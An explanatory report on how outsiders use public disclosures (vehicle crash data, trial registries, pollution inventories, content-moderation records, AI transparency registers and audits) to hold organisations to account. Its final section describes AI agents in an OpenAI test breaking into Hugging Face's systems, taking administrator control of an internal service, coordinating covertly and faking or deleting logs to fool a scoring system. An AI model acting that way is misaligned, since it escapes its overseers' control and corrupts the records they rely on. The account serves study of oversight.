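Tesla accounts for about 85 per cent of driver-assistance crash reports and withholds the narrative in 99.9 per cent of its own, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026). GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost no narratives. Electrek, the news site Lambert writes for, matches Tesla's reports to local news stories using the fields that are still public, such as the city, car model, speed and time of the crash.

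*Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) describes four fatal crashes from July 2026 that Electrek identified this way. Seven people died in them, and the public had not known that a driver-assistance system was on. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports two earlier matches in which a Tesla stopped in a live freeway lane and was hit from behind. Electrek could establish that the system was on but not why either car stopped. The Dutch regulator that approved FSD in April 2026 also sealed its safety review, at Tesla's request. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further matches. The matching has produced news coverage but does not appear to have led to a recall.

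The missing mileage limits what anyone can conclude from the totals. Tesla reported 135 driver-assistance crashes for March 2026 and a record 236 for July. If drivers used the systems for over 75 per cent more miles in July than in March, the crash rate fell. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that such reports are useful for monitoring incidents but cannot by themselves show which system is safer.

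A few operators of automated driving systems publish their mileage. Using such figures, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. Outsiders could check this finding, but a company with a poor crash rate has little reason to volunteer its mileage, so the published rates probably over-represent safer operators.

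In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) studied the types of crash rather than their frequency, so mileage data was not needed. A language model sorted the narratives of 2,450 crashes into standard types, and Jang compared driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with police-reported crashes of human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle in front.

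Jang also shows how easily a reader could misuse the data. Searching for reports that list no driver or operator finds almost only Waymo's crashes, because its rival Cruise recorded a remote operator for its driverless cars. Robotaxi companies often tow a car that cannot resume driving itself, even with little damage, so a count of towed cars exaggerates how bad the crashes were. The language model's output also tended to follow the operator's version of events. In 26 crashes, the data on points of contact indicated that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model's output matched this in only seven. Outsiders who use AI to read companies' reports about AI could easily repeat this error.

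### What prompted investigations and recalls

NHTSA's files record what prompted each investigation, so researchers can look for the influence of outside readers. Several investigations began with the mandatory reports, but the agency read those itself. A single report of a Waymo car hitting a child near a school prompted an investigation in January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). NHTSA cited three crash reports in another investigation, into unnecessary hard braking by Zoox robotaxis, which it said it closed after Zoox recalled and updated its software.

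Four reports of crashes in poor visibility led NHTSA to investigate Tesla's FSD in October 2024. The investigation initially covered about 2.4 million vehicles, and NHTSA escalated it in March 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) notes that Tesla began developing a fix the day after it reported a fatal crash from seven months earlier. Having to file the report may have prompted the fix, or Tesla may have only just learned of the crash. Tesla's analysis suggested that the fix might have affected three of the nine crashes NHTSA had identified.

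Outsiders contributed more to cases where the mandatory reports had gaps. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into Teslas that ran red lights or entered oncoming lanes with FSD on. It was based on 58 incidents, of which 44 came from complaints to the agency and the rest from crash reports and the media, according to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). Most of the complaints did not involve a crash, so the order would not have required Tesla to report them. An earlier investigation of Waymo also combined company crash reports with what NHTSA called publicly available reports, such as those of cars driving towards oncoming traffic. NHTSA closed it after two recalls, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025).

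The case with the best evidence of outside influence concerns school buses. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a bus that was letting children off. Nobody was hurt, and there was no crash to report. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, and its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) cites media coverage of the incident as the reason. Waymo updated its cars in November and formally recalled the software in 3,067 of them in December.

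Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that it discovered the problem through field monitoring and that its engineers found the cause in October. The company might therefore have fixed the software without any press coverage, though perhaps more slowly and without a formal recall.

After the recall, the school district in Austin, Texas, whose buses carry cameras, reported further incidents in January 2026. In one, a Waymo car stopped correctly and asked a remote human assistant whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigators. A description of the driving software alone would not have revealed this fault.

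Journalists have also helped expose possible gaps in the reports. NHTSA is auditing Tesla because many of its reports arrived months after the crashes. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) asks Tesla to explain why it did not report a crash described in a newspaper article. Tesla could face penalties of up to about $139 million for failing to answer fully.

No outsider is credited in these files for analysing the published crash data. NHTSA would have received the company reports without publishing them, and outsiders mainly supplied information about events missing from those reports. The strongest argument for publishing the crash data is therefore the independent research that uses it, from which the public has learned much more about robotaxis than about Tesla's driver assistance.

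### Drug trials that changed what they measured

A clinical-trial registry records, before a trial ends and ideally before it starts, which outcomes the researchers will use to judge a treatment. This makes it harder to pick favourable results afterwards. Suppose a useless drug has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to work on any one outcome. If researchers measure 20 independent outcomes, the chance that it appears to work on at least one is

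1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

Researchers can make a drug look effective without inventing any data by reporting only the one outcome that favored it. A reader can catch this by comparing the published article with the trial registry.

*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) compared the planned and reported outcomes of all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. On average, the articles correctly reported 76 per cent of the planned main outcomes and 55 per cent of the secondary ones, and added about five new outcomes without saying so. The team found faults serious enough for a correction letter in 58 trials (87 per cent).

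It sent all 58 letters, and the journals published 23, with a typical delay of 99 days. *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. Formal corrections were rarer, though the *BMJ* issued one for a trial of computer-based therapy for depression. Readers had checked every record and found faults in most, so the obstacle to oversight was almost entirely how the journals responded.

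Some editors and researchers disputed the findings. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* argued that a registry entry can be incomplete or out of date and that the trial's full protocol is a better guide. That objection is reasonable for some trials, but only 43 per cent of the trials studied had a public protocol written before the trial began. Outsiders had no better record than the registry for the rest. A careless registry entry may also make a correct article look wrong, so the 87 per cent figure should not be read as a rate of misconduct.

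Some of the same researchers had more success with a later project because they asked a simpler question and found a more powerful ally. European rules require sponsors to post trial results on a public register, usually within a year of completion. *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues, 2018) found that sponsors had reported results for only about half of 7,274 trials. Companies had reported 68 per cent of theirs, while universities and other non-commercial sponsors had reported 11 per cent.

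The team published the results on a regularly updated website that named and ranked sponsors. In January 2019 the chair of a British parliamentary committee wrote to universities about their missing results and warned that the committee might call them to give evidence. Several universities then cleared much of their backlog. It is easy to check whether a result is missing, a university can fix the omission by uploading a file, and its managers want to avoid having to explain it to members of parliament.

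The United States has a similar law that allows heavy fines. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that sponsors had reported results for 41 per cent of 4,209 trials within the one-year deadline, and for 64 per cent when late reports were included. The regulator had not fined anyone when the study appeared, so sponsors had little reason to fear the penalty.

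### Factory pollution

The US Toxics Release Inventory is often cited as a success for disclosure. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Factories estimate how much of each listed chemical they release into air, water and land, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has published the figures by site since 1989.

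*Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies listed in the first release of pollution data lost an average of $4.1 million in market value that day. Journalists were more likely to write about companies with larger emissions. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut emissions more than others in their industries.

Some companies acted before the inventory was first published. In 1988, the chemical maker Monsanto promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90 per cent within about four years. Legislators also used the new national totals when they strengthened the Clean Air Act in 1990. The inventory thus contributed to binding rules, contrary to the sceptics' worry that disclosure replaces them.

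Studies disagree about whether the data affects house prices. In *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities*, Bui and Mayer (2003) found no significant effect in Massachusetts. In *Do environmental right-to-know laws affect markets?*, Mastromonaco (2015) found that prices near a factory fell by up to 11 per cent when a rule change added it to the inventory. Mastromonaco may have found an effect because those factories were already operating, so the rule mainly changed what buyers could learn about them. Neither study shows that residents persuaded a factory to pollute less.

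Reported releases fell by nearly half between 1988 and 2000, but researchers disagree about how much of that drop was real. Natan and Miller (1998), in *Are Toxics Release Inventory Reductions Real?*, attributed many large reductions at individual factories to changes in reporting. A factory could, for example, reclassify a recycling process so that it no longer had to report the chemicals involved.

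Reporting thresholds can also make pollution appear to fall more than it did. Suppose a factory must report its releases of a solvent if it uses at least 10,000 pounds a year. It uses 10,500 pounds and releases 4,000 of them. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds, releases 3,800 and does not have to report. The inventory shows a fall of 4,000 pounds, but releases fell by only 200. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated that such effects could explain up to 40 per cent of the reported decline in Massachusetts.

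De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the inventory with EPA air monitors and found that large reported reductions did not always match the monitor readings. They also examined the first digits of the reported figures. In many sets of real measurements, about 30 per cent of figures begin with 1 and fewer than 5 per cent begin with 9, a pattern called Benford's law. Reports for lead and nitric acid departed from this pattern in ways that suggested inaccurate reporting.

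Publication probably caused only part of the real fall in toxic pollution, which was smaller than the reported fall. Factories also faced stricter pollution laws in the 1990s, and equipment installed to meet those laws often removes toxic chemicals too. The share-price studies are still good evidence that publication embarrassed some companies into acting.

### The EU's database of removed posts

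The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms to record every decision to remove or restrict users' content, with a reason, in a public database. Earlier transparency reports gave only totals covering six months or more, as *Automated Transparency* (2024) points out. The database opened in September 2023, and in the second half of 2025 the eight largest social media platforms alone added 630 million records.

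Academics are the most visible users of the records, and they have mostly found problems with them. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) checked the records from those six months against the platforms' periodic reports. All eight platforms had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency or completeness. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Counting every Dutch business and foreign tourist as a separate user would still leave the total far below 47 million.

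Earlier research found that X, Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their own reports but recorded no fully automated decisions in the database, according to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025). Another study, cited in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026), found that TikTok reported nearly 350 times as many actions per user as X. TikTok may moderate far more, or the two platforms may count actions differently.

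The database leaves out the posts, so researchers can't judge whether a platform was right to remove them. For example, a record may show that a platform removed a video for breaking its terms, but it doesn't include the video. The person who posted the video could judge the decision, but they receive the platform's explanation directly and don't need the database.

The European Parliament elections of June 2024 were a good test of whether the records could support oversight. Facebook, Instagram and YouTube had described extensive measures to protect the vote. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.58 billion records from the eight platforms over eight months and found no meaningful change in moderation around the elections. The researchers could not tell whether the platforms had done little or had acted in ways the database did not show.

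Between the periods covered by these two studies, the platforms' submissions fell from about 198 million records a month in 2024 to about 105 million a month in late 2025. The platforms may have removed far less content or changed how they record removals, but the totals alone can't show which.

The research influenced the rules on reporting. The European Commission introduced standard templates for the periodic reports from July 2025 and adjusted the database to match, though Trujillo and colleagues still found many of the old problems afterwards. Enforcement has had little visible connection to the database. The Commission's first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned X's paid blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to public data. Outsiders have analysed billions of moderation decisions, but there is no clear case in which their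 work led a platform to moderate differently.

### Why only some of the records led to action

The COMPare letters are an unusually direct test of how much the recipient's response matters. One team sent similar letters about similar faults within a few months, and some journals published all the letters they received while others published none. The editors' attitudes probably explain most of that difference. Editors were free to ignore the letters, whereas a carmaker that ignores NHTSA risks a large fine and a British university could expect questions in parliament.

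Outsiders also needed evidence that didn't come from the company. Bus cameras recorded what Waymo's cars did, and air monitors measured chemicals regardless of what a factory reported. Researchers studying content moderation could mostly only compare a platform's records with the platform's own reports. When the two disagreed, the researchers knew that something was wrong but not which version was right. Outside evidence will also exist for some AI incidents and not others. Hugging Face could publish its own account of the break-in by OpenAI's models because the attack took place on Hugging Face's systems. If a model deceives its developer during an internal test, there may be no outside evidence.

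Simple figures about a named organisation had more effect than detailed records that readers had to interpret. An investor could read one company's toxic emissions in a minute, and a university could see how many of its own trial results were missing. Such figures are easy to manipulate, as the factories' reductions that existed only on paper show, so somebody has to check a sample of them against measurements.

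The vehicle cases suggest that an authority's willingness to receive evidence can matter as much as what it publishes. On 23 September 2026, NHTSA received a petition from an outsider who alleged that Tesla's robotaxis were speeding in school zones and supplied links to three videos. The agency opened a case 16 days later to decide whether to grant the petition, according to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). The petitioner did not need access to Tesla's records because the evidence came from the street.

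## What AI disclosures leave out

People could film Tesla's robotaxis on the street, but they can't film a training run or hiring software. For most AI systems, outsiders depend on what developers, public agencies and employers publish about themselves. Researchers have compared several kinds of these records with what a reader would need to know, and found that the facts most useful for oversight are often missing.

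### What companies publish about their models

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has tracked AI companies' disclosures since 2023. Foundation models are large models, such as those behind chatbots, that many products can share. A team from Stanford and other American universities checks each company's main model against 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company discloses the size of its training data, and awards a point for each yes. Two researchers score every indicator separately, and the company can then dispute the result.

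| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score | Share of contacted companies that agreed to prepare a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Team gathered public information itself |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | 74% |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | 30% |

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) conclude that the progress of 2024 has reversed. The reversal is smaller than the fall in the average score, because only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same and the team made several others stricter. A company could once earn a point by describing its model's abilities as broadly as "text generation", but now it must list the abilities it trained the model to have. The latest edition also added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which scored between 14 and 32. Without those four, the average would be about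 49.

Some of the decline in transparency scores reflects companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Fewer companies cooperated, and one that declined said its team was too busy.

IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Wan and colleagues infer from this range that disclosure depends mostly on how much a company cares about it, since IBM was able to publish facts that others withheld. That is plausible, but IBM's model cost only about $10 million to build, and a company spending far more on a frontier model probably has more secrets that a competitor would want.

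Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, where they earned 15 per cent of the available points on average. They earned 25 per cent for data on how people use the models and 26 per cent for computing power. A more recent check suggests that training data remains obscure even when anyone can download the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable downloadable models and found that none came with the full data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

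The gaps in test results matter more for oversight. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. If the answers were in a model's training data, a high score may reflect memorization instead of ability.

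Only four companies tested their models for risks before release and published the results at release. Wan and colleagues suggest a commercial reason: good results on capability tests help sell a model, while bad results on risk tests invite lawsuits. Three companies published evidence that their safeguards worked, but nobody outside those companies could reproduce any of it.

The team chose the models in May 2025, before California's SB 53 and AB 2013 took effect. The index therefore mostly measures what companies disclosed voluntarily, and the next edition should better show what the laws have changed.

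### Models that companies use internally

Companies normally publish a system card when they release a model, so a model kept for a company's own staff may never get one. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes what developers should report about these models and about public models that do sensitive work inside the company, such as writing training code or testing other models. The same model may run both a customer's chatbot and an agent that can edit the next model's training code, but the agent could do much more damage.

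SB 53 already requires confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires developers to describe how they have used each model. Neither specifies which facts to include. Charnock and colleagues suggest questions about capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance, and would start with these four:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how does it plan to respond to them?
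- How do the internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models in relevant fields?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

The answer to the last question would be a number that readers could compare over time. If a developer reported that experts reviewed 80 per cent of changes in January and 20 per cent in December, outsiders would learn that humans were checking much less of the work, even if nothing had yet gone wrong.

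Developers would report whenever their internal use changed significantly, and at least every 90 days. If little had changed, they could mostly reaffirm the previous report. The public would get a summary, and regulators or trusted evaluators would get the sensitive details.

Charnock and colleagues admit that outsiders would struggle to verify these reports, and that a developer could understate its risks. They think developers would have little temptation to do so, because SB 53 makes large developers publish their safety frameworks, which later evidence could contradict. This seems optimistic, since the company holds most of the evidence about its internal models. Outside checks are possible, as METR has examined internal models at four leading developers, but all four had agreed to the examination.

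Governments that test models may disclose little as well. A US executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. By early November the administration was refusing to release information about it, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026). Without that information, outsiders can't tell what the tests cover or whether a bad result has any consequences.

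### Canada's register of government AI

In November 2025 Canada published its first register of AI systems across the federal government. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries. They counted the answers in fields such as the developer, the intended users and the use of personal information. They then read the descriptions to see what a reader could learn about the data, the official procedures around each system and the judgement left to staff.

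The register does provide a basic inventory. Government employees are the intended users of 86 per cent of the systems. Of all the systems, 39 per cent were in use and 44 per cent were still in development. Outside vendors built 38 per cent, including 46 systems from Microsoft.

Many governments can't provide even this much information. New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, said in 2025 that the state had no inventory of the AI it used (statement reposted by Public Personnel Law, 2025). New York City relies on its agencies to report their own tools (City & State, 2026). A city spokesman pointed out that the latest annual report listed a record number of tools, but the increase could reflect either greater use of AI or fuller reporting.

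Canada's entries give less detail about the points where a system affects people most. The border agency's Fuzzy Search helps to flag high-risk travellers and goods, and draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. Yet its entry contains almost nothing about how officers review the flags. A traveller can't learn from it whether a flag makes screening compulsory or whether an officer may ignore it.

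Das and colleagues found similar gaps across the register. Departments rarely described how they trained staff to use a system or recognise its mistakes. In some entries they made clear that a system was experimental, but in others they promised accuracy or efficiency without mentioning errors. About a quarter of entries did not specify what data the system used.

Das and colleagues argue from these patterns that the register presents AI as a set of reliable tools, even though some of the systems shape decisions that people might want to contest. Their reading depends on a framework they chose in advance, and staff may have had training that the register doesn't mention. None of the fields that Das and colleagues list covers training or human review, so many departments may have left these out because the form had no place for them.

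Whole systems may also be missing. Canada has more than 200 federal departments and agencies, but only 42 appear in the register. Some of the others presumably use no AI, but a reader can't tell which. The register also doesn't name Chinook, software that immigration officials use to process visa and permit applications. Chinook had already attracted public criticism. The immigration department may have omitted it or listed it under another name.

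Federal agencies must also assess automated decision systems and publish the results. Das and colleagues cite a study that found public assessments for only 4 per cent, or about 12, of 303 automated tools. Some of the other tools may not have needed an assessment, but readers would have to investigate each one to find out.

### Vendors' answers to public buyers

A government that buys an AI system can publish only what it knows, and much of that comes from the vendor. In the United States, the GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local governments, wrote a standard form called the AI FactSheet, with 23 open-ended questions for vendors. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the form helps agencies vet products, by scoring 39 completed forms on a three-point scale and interviewing 19 people from vendors and public agencies.

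Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms got the top score for this. Twenty-two forms got the lowest score on training data. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one forms gave no performance results, although 18 of these mentioned a way to measure performance. Another vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test. No vendor reported results on a publicly available dataset, which would have let an agency compare two products.

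Publishing the forms seems to have made some of the answers worse. The coalition keeps them in a searchable public collection, which several vendors saw as a place to attract customers. They also worried that competitors would read any technical details. Even a candid vendor may be unable to answer, because many products use another company's model and the vendor has never seen its training data.

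The forms were more useful for starting a conversation than for evaluating a product. A privacy specialist at one city recalled a vendor that did its best to answer because it "felt safe in the relationship". An agency can also use a vague answer to decide what to ask next. But the forms rarely contain enough for an agency to judge whether a product works, and Kuehnert and colleagues advise the coalition not to certify products based on the forms alone. They expect agencies to also need independent audits, trials or their own tests. Their sample consists of vendors that had completed the form, so it may make the industry look better than it is.

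### New York City's hiring law

New York City went further and made disclosure mandatory, with fines for employers that don't comply. Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, applies to software that scores or ranks job applicants. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that employers using such a tool must have an independent auditor check it every year for bias by sex and race, post a summary of the results online, and notify candidates.

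The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate by that of the most successful group. If the software selects 50 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women, the ratio for women is

36% ÷ 50% = 0.72

American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a lower ratio and keep using the software.

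A few months after the law took effect, 155 student investigators looked for these disclosures at 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). The researchers could not show that any of the employers without a disclosure they could find had broken the law, although the low counts might suggest widespread violations.

The reason is the law's definition of a hiring tool. It covers software only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers could buy the same product, and one would have to publish an audit while the other would not because it gives more weight to interviews. Each employer decides whether its software qualifies, and outsiders have no formal way to challenge the decision.

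An employer with no audit on its website might use no such software, or might use it in a way the law doesn't cover. It might be waiting for an auditor, have never heard of the law, or have put the report where nobody could find it. It might also have seen the results and decided that publishing them was too risky. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance". They could measure how many employers had complied but not how many had failed to.

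Employers also had a reason to avoid finding out whether their tools discriminated. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, which the researchers put at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. A discrimination case could cost much more, and a published audit might help someone bring one.

Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, or employers with worse results may not have published them. Applicants gained little either way. Consumer Reports, one of the organisations behind the study, concludes in *New Research* that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits.

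In December 2025 the state Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined 32 companies and flagged one problem. State auditors found at least 17 potential violations in the same group, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. These were only potential violations, but the large difference suggests that the department missed problems a more careful check could find.

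The department had particular trouble with employers that did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The students had much the same difficulty. The department has since promised more proactive enforcement.

### Why outsiders can't estimate what is missing

The 18 audits illustrate a problem with any record that people publish about themselves. Let T be the number of employers that the law covers and d the share of them that publish an audit. The students could observe only the product:

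audits published = d × T

The compliance rate was 100 per cent if the law covered only the 18 employers that published reports, and 4.6 per cent if it covered all 391. The 18 reports are consistent with either rate or anything in between, so reading them more closely would not reveal the actual rate.

Published records can also mislead readers about the ones withheld. Suppose 100 employers audit their software and 40 find a ratio below 0.8. If those 40 publish nothing and 18 of the other 60 publish their audits, readers will see only reassuring ratios of 0.8 or higher.

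To estimate what is missing, outsiders need a second source. Biologists who count fish face a similar problem, and solve it by catching two samples and seeing how many fish turn up in both. Suppose a government register lists 400 AI systems, and journalists compile a separate list of 50 from contracts and court cases. If 30 of the 50 are also in the register, the register probably covers about 60 per cent of all systems, which suggests a total of

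400 × 50 ÷ 30 ≈ 667

This method works only if the two lists are independent. Journalists tend to find controversial systems, and if departments are more likely to leave those out, the register will look less complete than it is. If both lists favour large, well-known systems, it will look more complete than it is. In either case, outsiders can use the comparison to ask about particular systems by name, as Das and colleagues could with Chinook.

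It is hard even to confirm that a company has not disclosed something. For six companies, the transparency index team searched by hand and an AI agent searched separately. On average, the agent found relevant material that the humans had missed on 13 indicators per company, and the humans found material that the agent had missed on 8. Experts had to discard some of what the agent found. Anyone should therefore ask a company about a missing fact before accusing it of withholding that fact, as Wan and colleagues did.

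### Ways to make omissions visible

Asking companies standard questions is the remedy with the most evidence behind it. When the index team first asked companies to complete a standard report in 2024, the companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025, scores rose by an average of 9.7 points after companies saw their provisional results and responded. Earlier research found that 11 of 16 companies published nothing about how they protected their model weights from theft. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed such measures, some of them because the team had asked. But most of the companies contacted in 2025 refused to take part, as they were free to do, so these gains may not extend to the most secretive ones.

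The wording of the questions also affects what vendors disclose. All the GovAI vendors answered the same 23 questions, but the open text boxes let them answer with slogans. A form could instead ask for the name of the test, the number of cases and the error rate. A vendor with no results would then have to leave those fields visibly blank.

A missing disclosure can still mean several things, so some proposals would require organisations to declare when they have nothing to report. If New York City required every large employer to state whether it used hiring software and explain any exemption it claimed, regulators would know roughly how many audits to expect. An employer that did not respond would be in violation. Canada could similarly ask the roughly 160 federal bodies missing from its register to confirm that they use no AI. SB 53's deadlines for reporting incidents do not solve this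 problem, because they produce no record when a developer decides that nothing reportable has happened.

There is little direct evidence that such declarations work, but the index offers some encouragement. In 2024 several companies that had been ambiguously silent about human labour clarified that they had used none to create training data, which a former contractor could dispute. Since 2025 a company can also earn a point by admitting that it does not know a fact and naming whoever does. Charnock and colleagues propose quarterly reports in which a developer would similarly have to confirm when little had changed. However, "nothing to report" is easy to write, and careless or false declarations are likely if nobody checks them.

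Employees often know what their company has left out. For example, a doctor and a nurse raised the alarm about the Slovak hospital's overpriced scanner. SB 53 includes whistleblower protections, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. Aviation's confidential reporting system suggests that people disclose more when they are safe from punishment. But those reports mostly concern individual errors, and an engineer who exposes an employer's deception takes a larger risk.

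Fines for false statements, however large, don't make vague disclosures more informative, and a vague disclosure is hard to prove false. One GovAI vendor, for example, described its training data as "diverse, open-source datasets curated from the Internet". The deterrent effect of SB 53's fines for false statements also depends on somebody obtaining contrary evidence, and outsiders already dispute whether some developers comply with the law.

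New York's experience gives a rough idea of how weak a penalty becomes when detection is poor. If the city notices one violation in 17, an employer that stays silent all year can expect to pay about $32,000, even at the theoretical maximum fine:

$547,500 ÷ 17 ≈ $32,000

A large employer might reasonably prefer that to publishing evidence of discrimination.

Inspections could make violations more likely to be detected and show how much is missing. Suppose officials picked 100 employers at random, examined how each one used its hiring software, and found that the law covered 30 of them. If 6 of the 30 had published an audit, officials could estimate that about 20 per cent of covered employers were complying. The students could not have worked out that figure from websites, however many they checked. But officials would need the power to demand evidence. According to *Null Compliance*, the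 city's law relies on complaints and gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative.

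## How outsiders have used AI disclosures so far

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case so far of outsiders acting on disclosures about AI. The public first learned of it on 16 July from the company's own *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The disclosure reported that an autonomous AI agent had entered part of Hugging Face's systems and left a log of more than 17,000 actions. Hugging Face had told law enforcement but did not know which model was behind the attack.

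OpenAI did not yet know the source of the attack either. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert. The company traced the attack to models it had been testing, then told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

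California's law did not require any of these announcements. The timing suggests that OpenAI's admission led the other two companies to look for similar events, or made it less embarrassing to admit them.

More accounts followed over the next six weeks. Reuters interviewed people familiar with OpenAI's practices, OpenAI published a technical report, and three outside investigators wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) with Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit.

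| Source | Date | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 16 and 29 July | An AI agent had attacked it; later, a timeline with code and evidence from its systems |
| OpenAI's first post | 21 July | Its own models were responsible, and it had turned off some safeguards for the test |
| Reuters | 24 July | OpenAI had missed the attack for a week, and earlier tests had produced warning signs |
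| OpenAI staff at a security conference | 5 August | The agents had coordinated on an improvised message board, and the events leading up to the attack began in May |
| OpenAI's technical report | 26 August | Staff had investigated related alerts in June and early July |
| METR and Redwood Research | 26 August | How many agents took part, what they were trying to do and how they tried to hide it |

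OpenAI's technical report contained some of the most damaging facts about the company's conduct. On 27 June, a security tool detected unusual activity. On-call staff traced it to a hacking test but advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July, four days before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI conceded that some of these early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

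Hugging Face could not have discovered those dates from its own logs. But OpenAI decided what to leave out of its report. Forlini pointed out that the report omitted the exact instructions OpenAI gave the agents and, unlike Hugging Face's report, contained no code.

Outside experts had asked for much of this information in July. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists their questions, including how long OpenAI took to notice the breach and whether similar incidents should have warned it. OpenAI's August report answered both. Many of the questions came from employees of OpenAI and its competitors, which supports Cotra's view that researchers at rival companies make good readers. It's unclear whether OpenAI would have published the answers if nobody had asked.

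### Why California did not require a report

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena had already concluded that the law arguably did not apply. The only category of incident that might have applied was a model deceiving its developer.

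In July, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR later found that the agents had put extensive work into faking or deleting records of their actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR reviewed contained faked entries, all small in scale.

This does not prove that OpenAI broke the law. The agents were trying to fool an automated scoring system, and SB 53 also requires evidence of materially increased catastrophic risk. But the public evidence of deception appeared 16 days after Snow's statement, and only because OpenAI had let investigators in. Arnold and Llerena object to this order because they think a reporting law should produce the information officials need to judge an incident, whereas SB 53 makes the duty to report depend on already having it.

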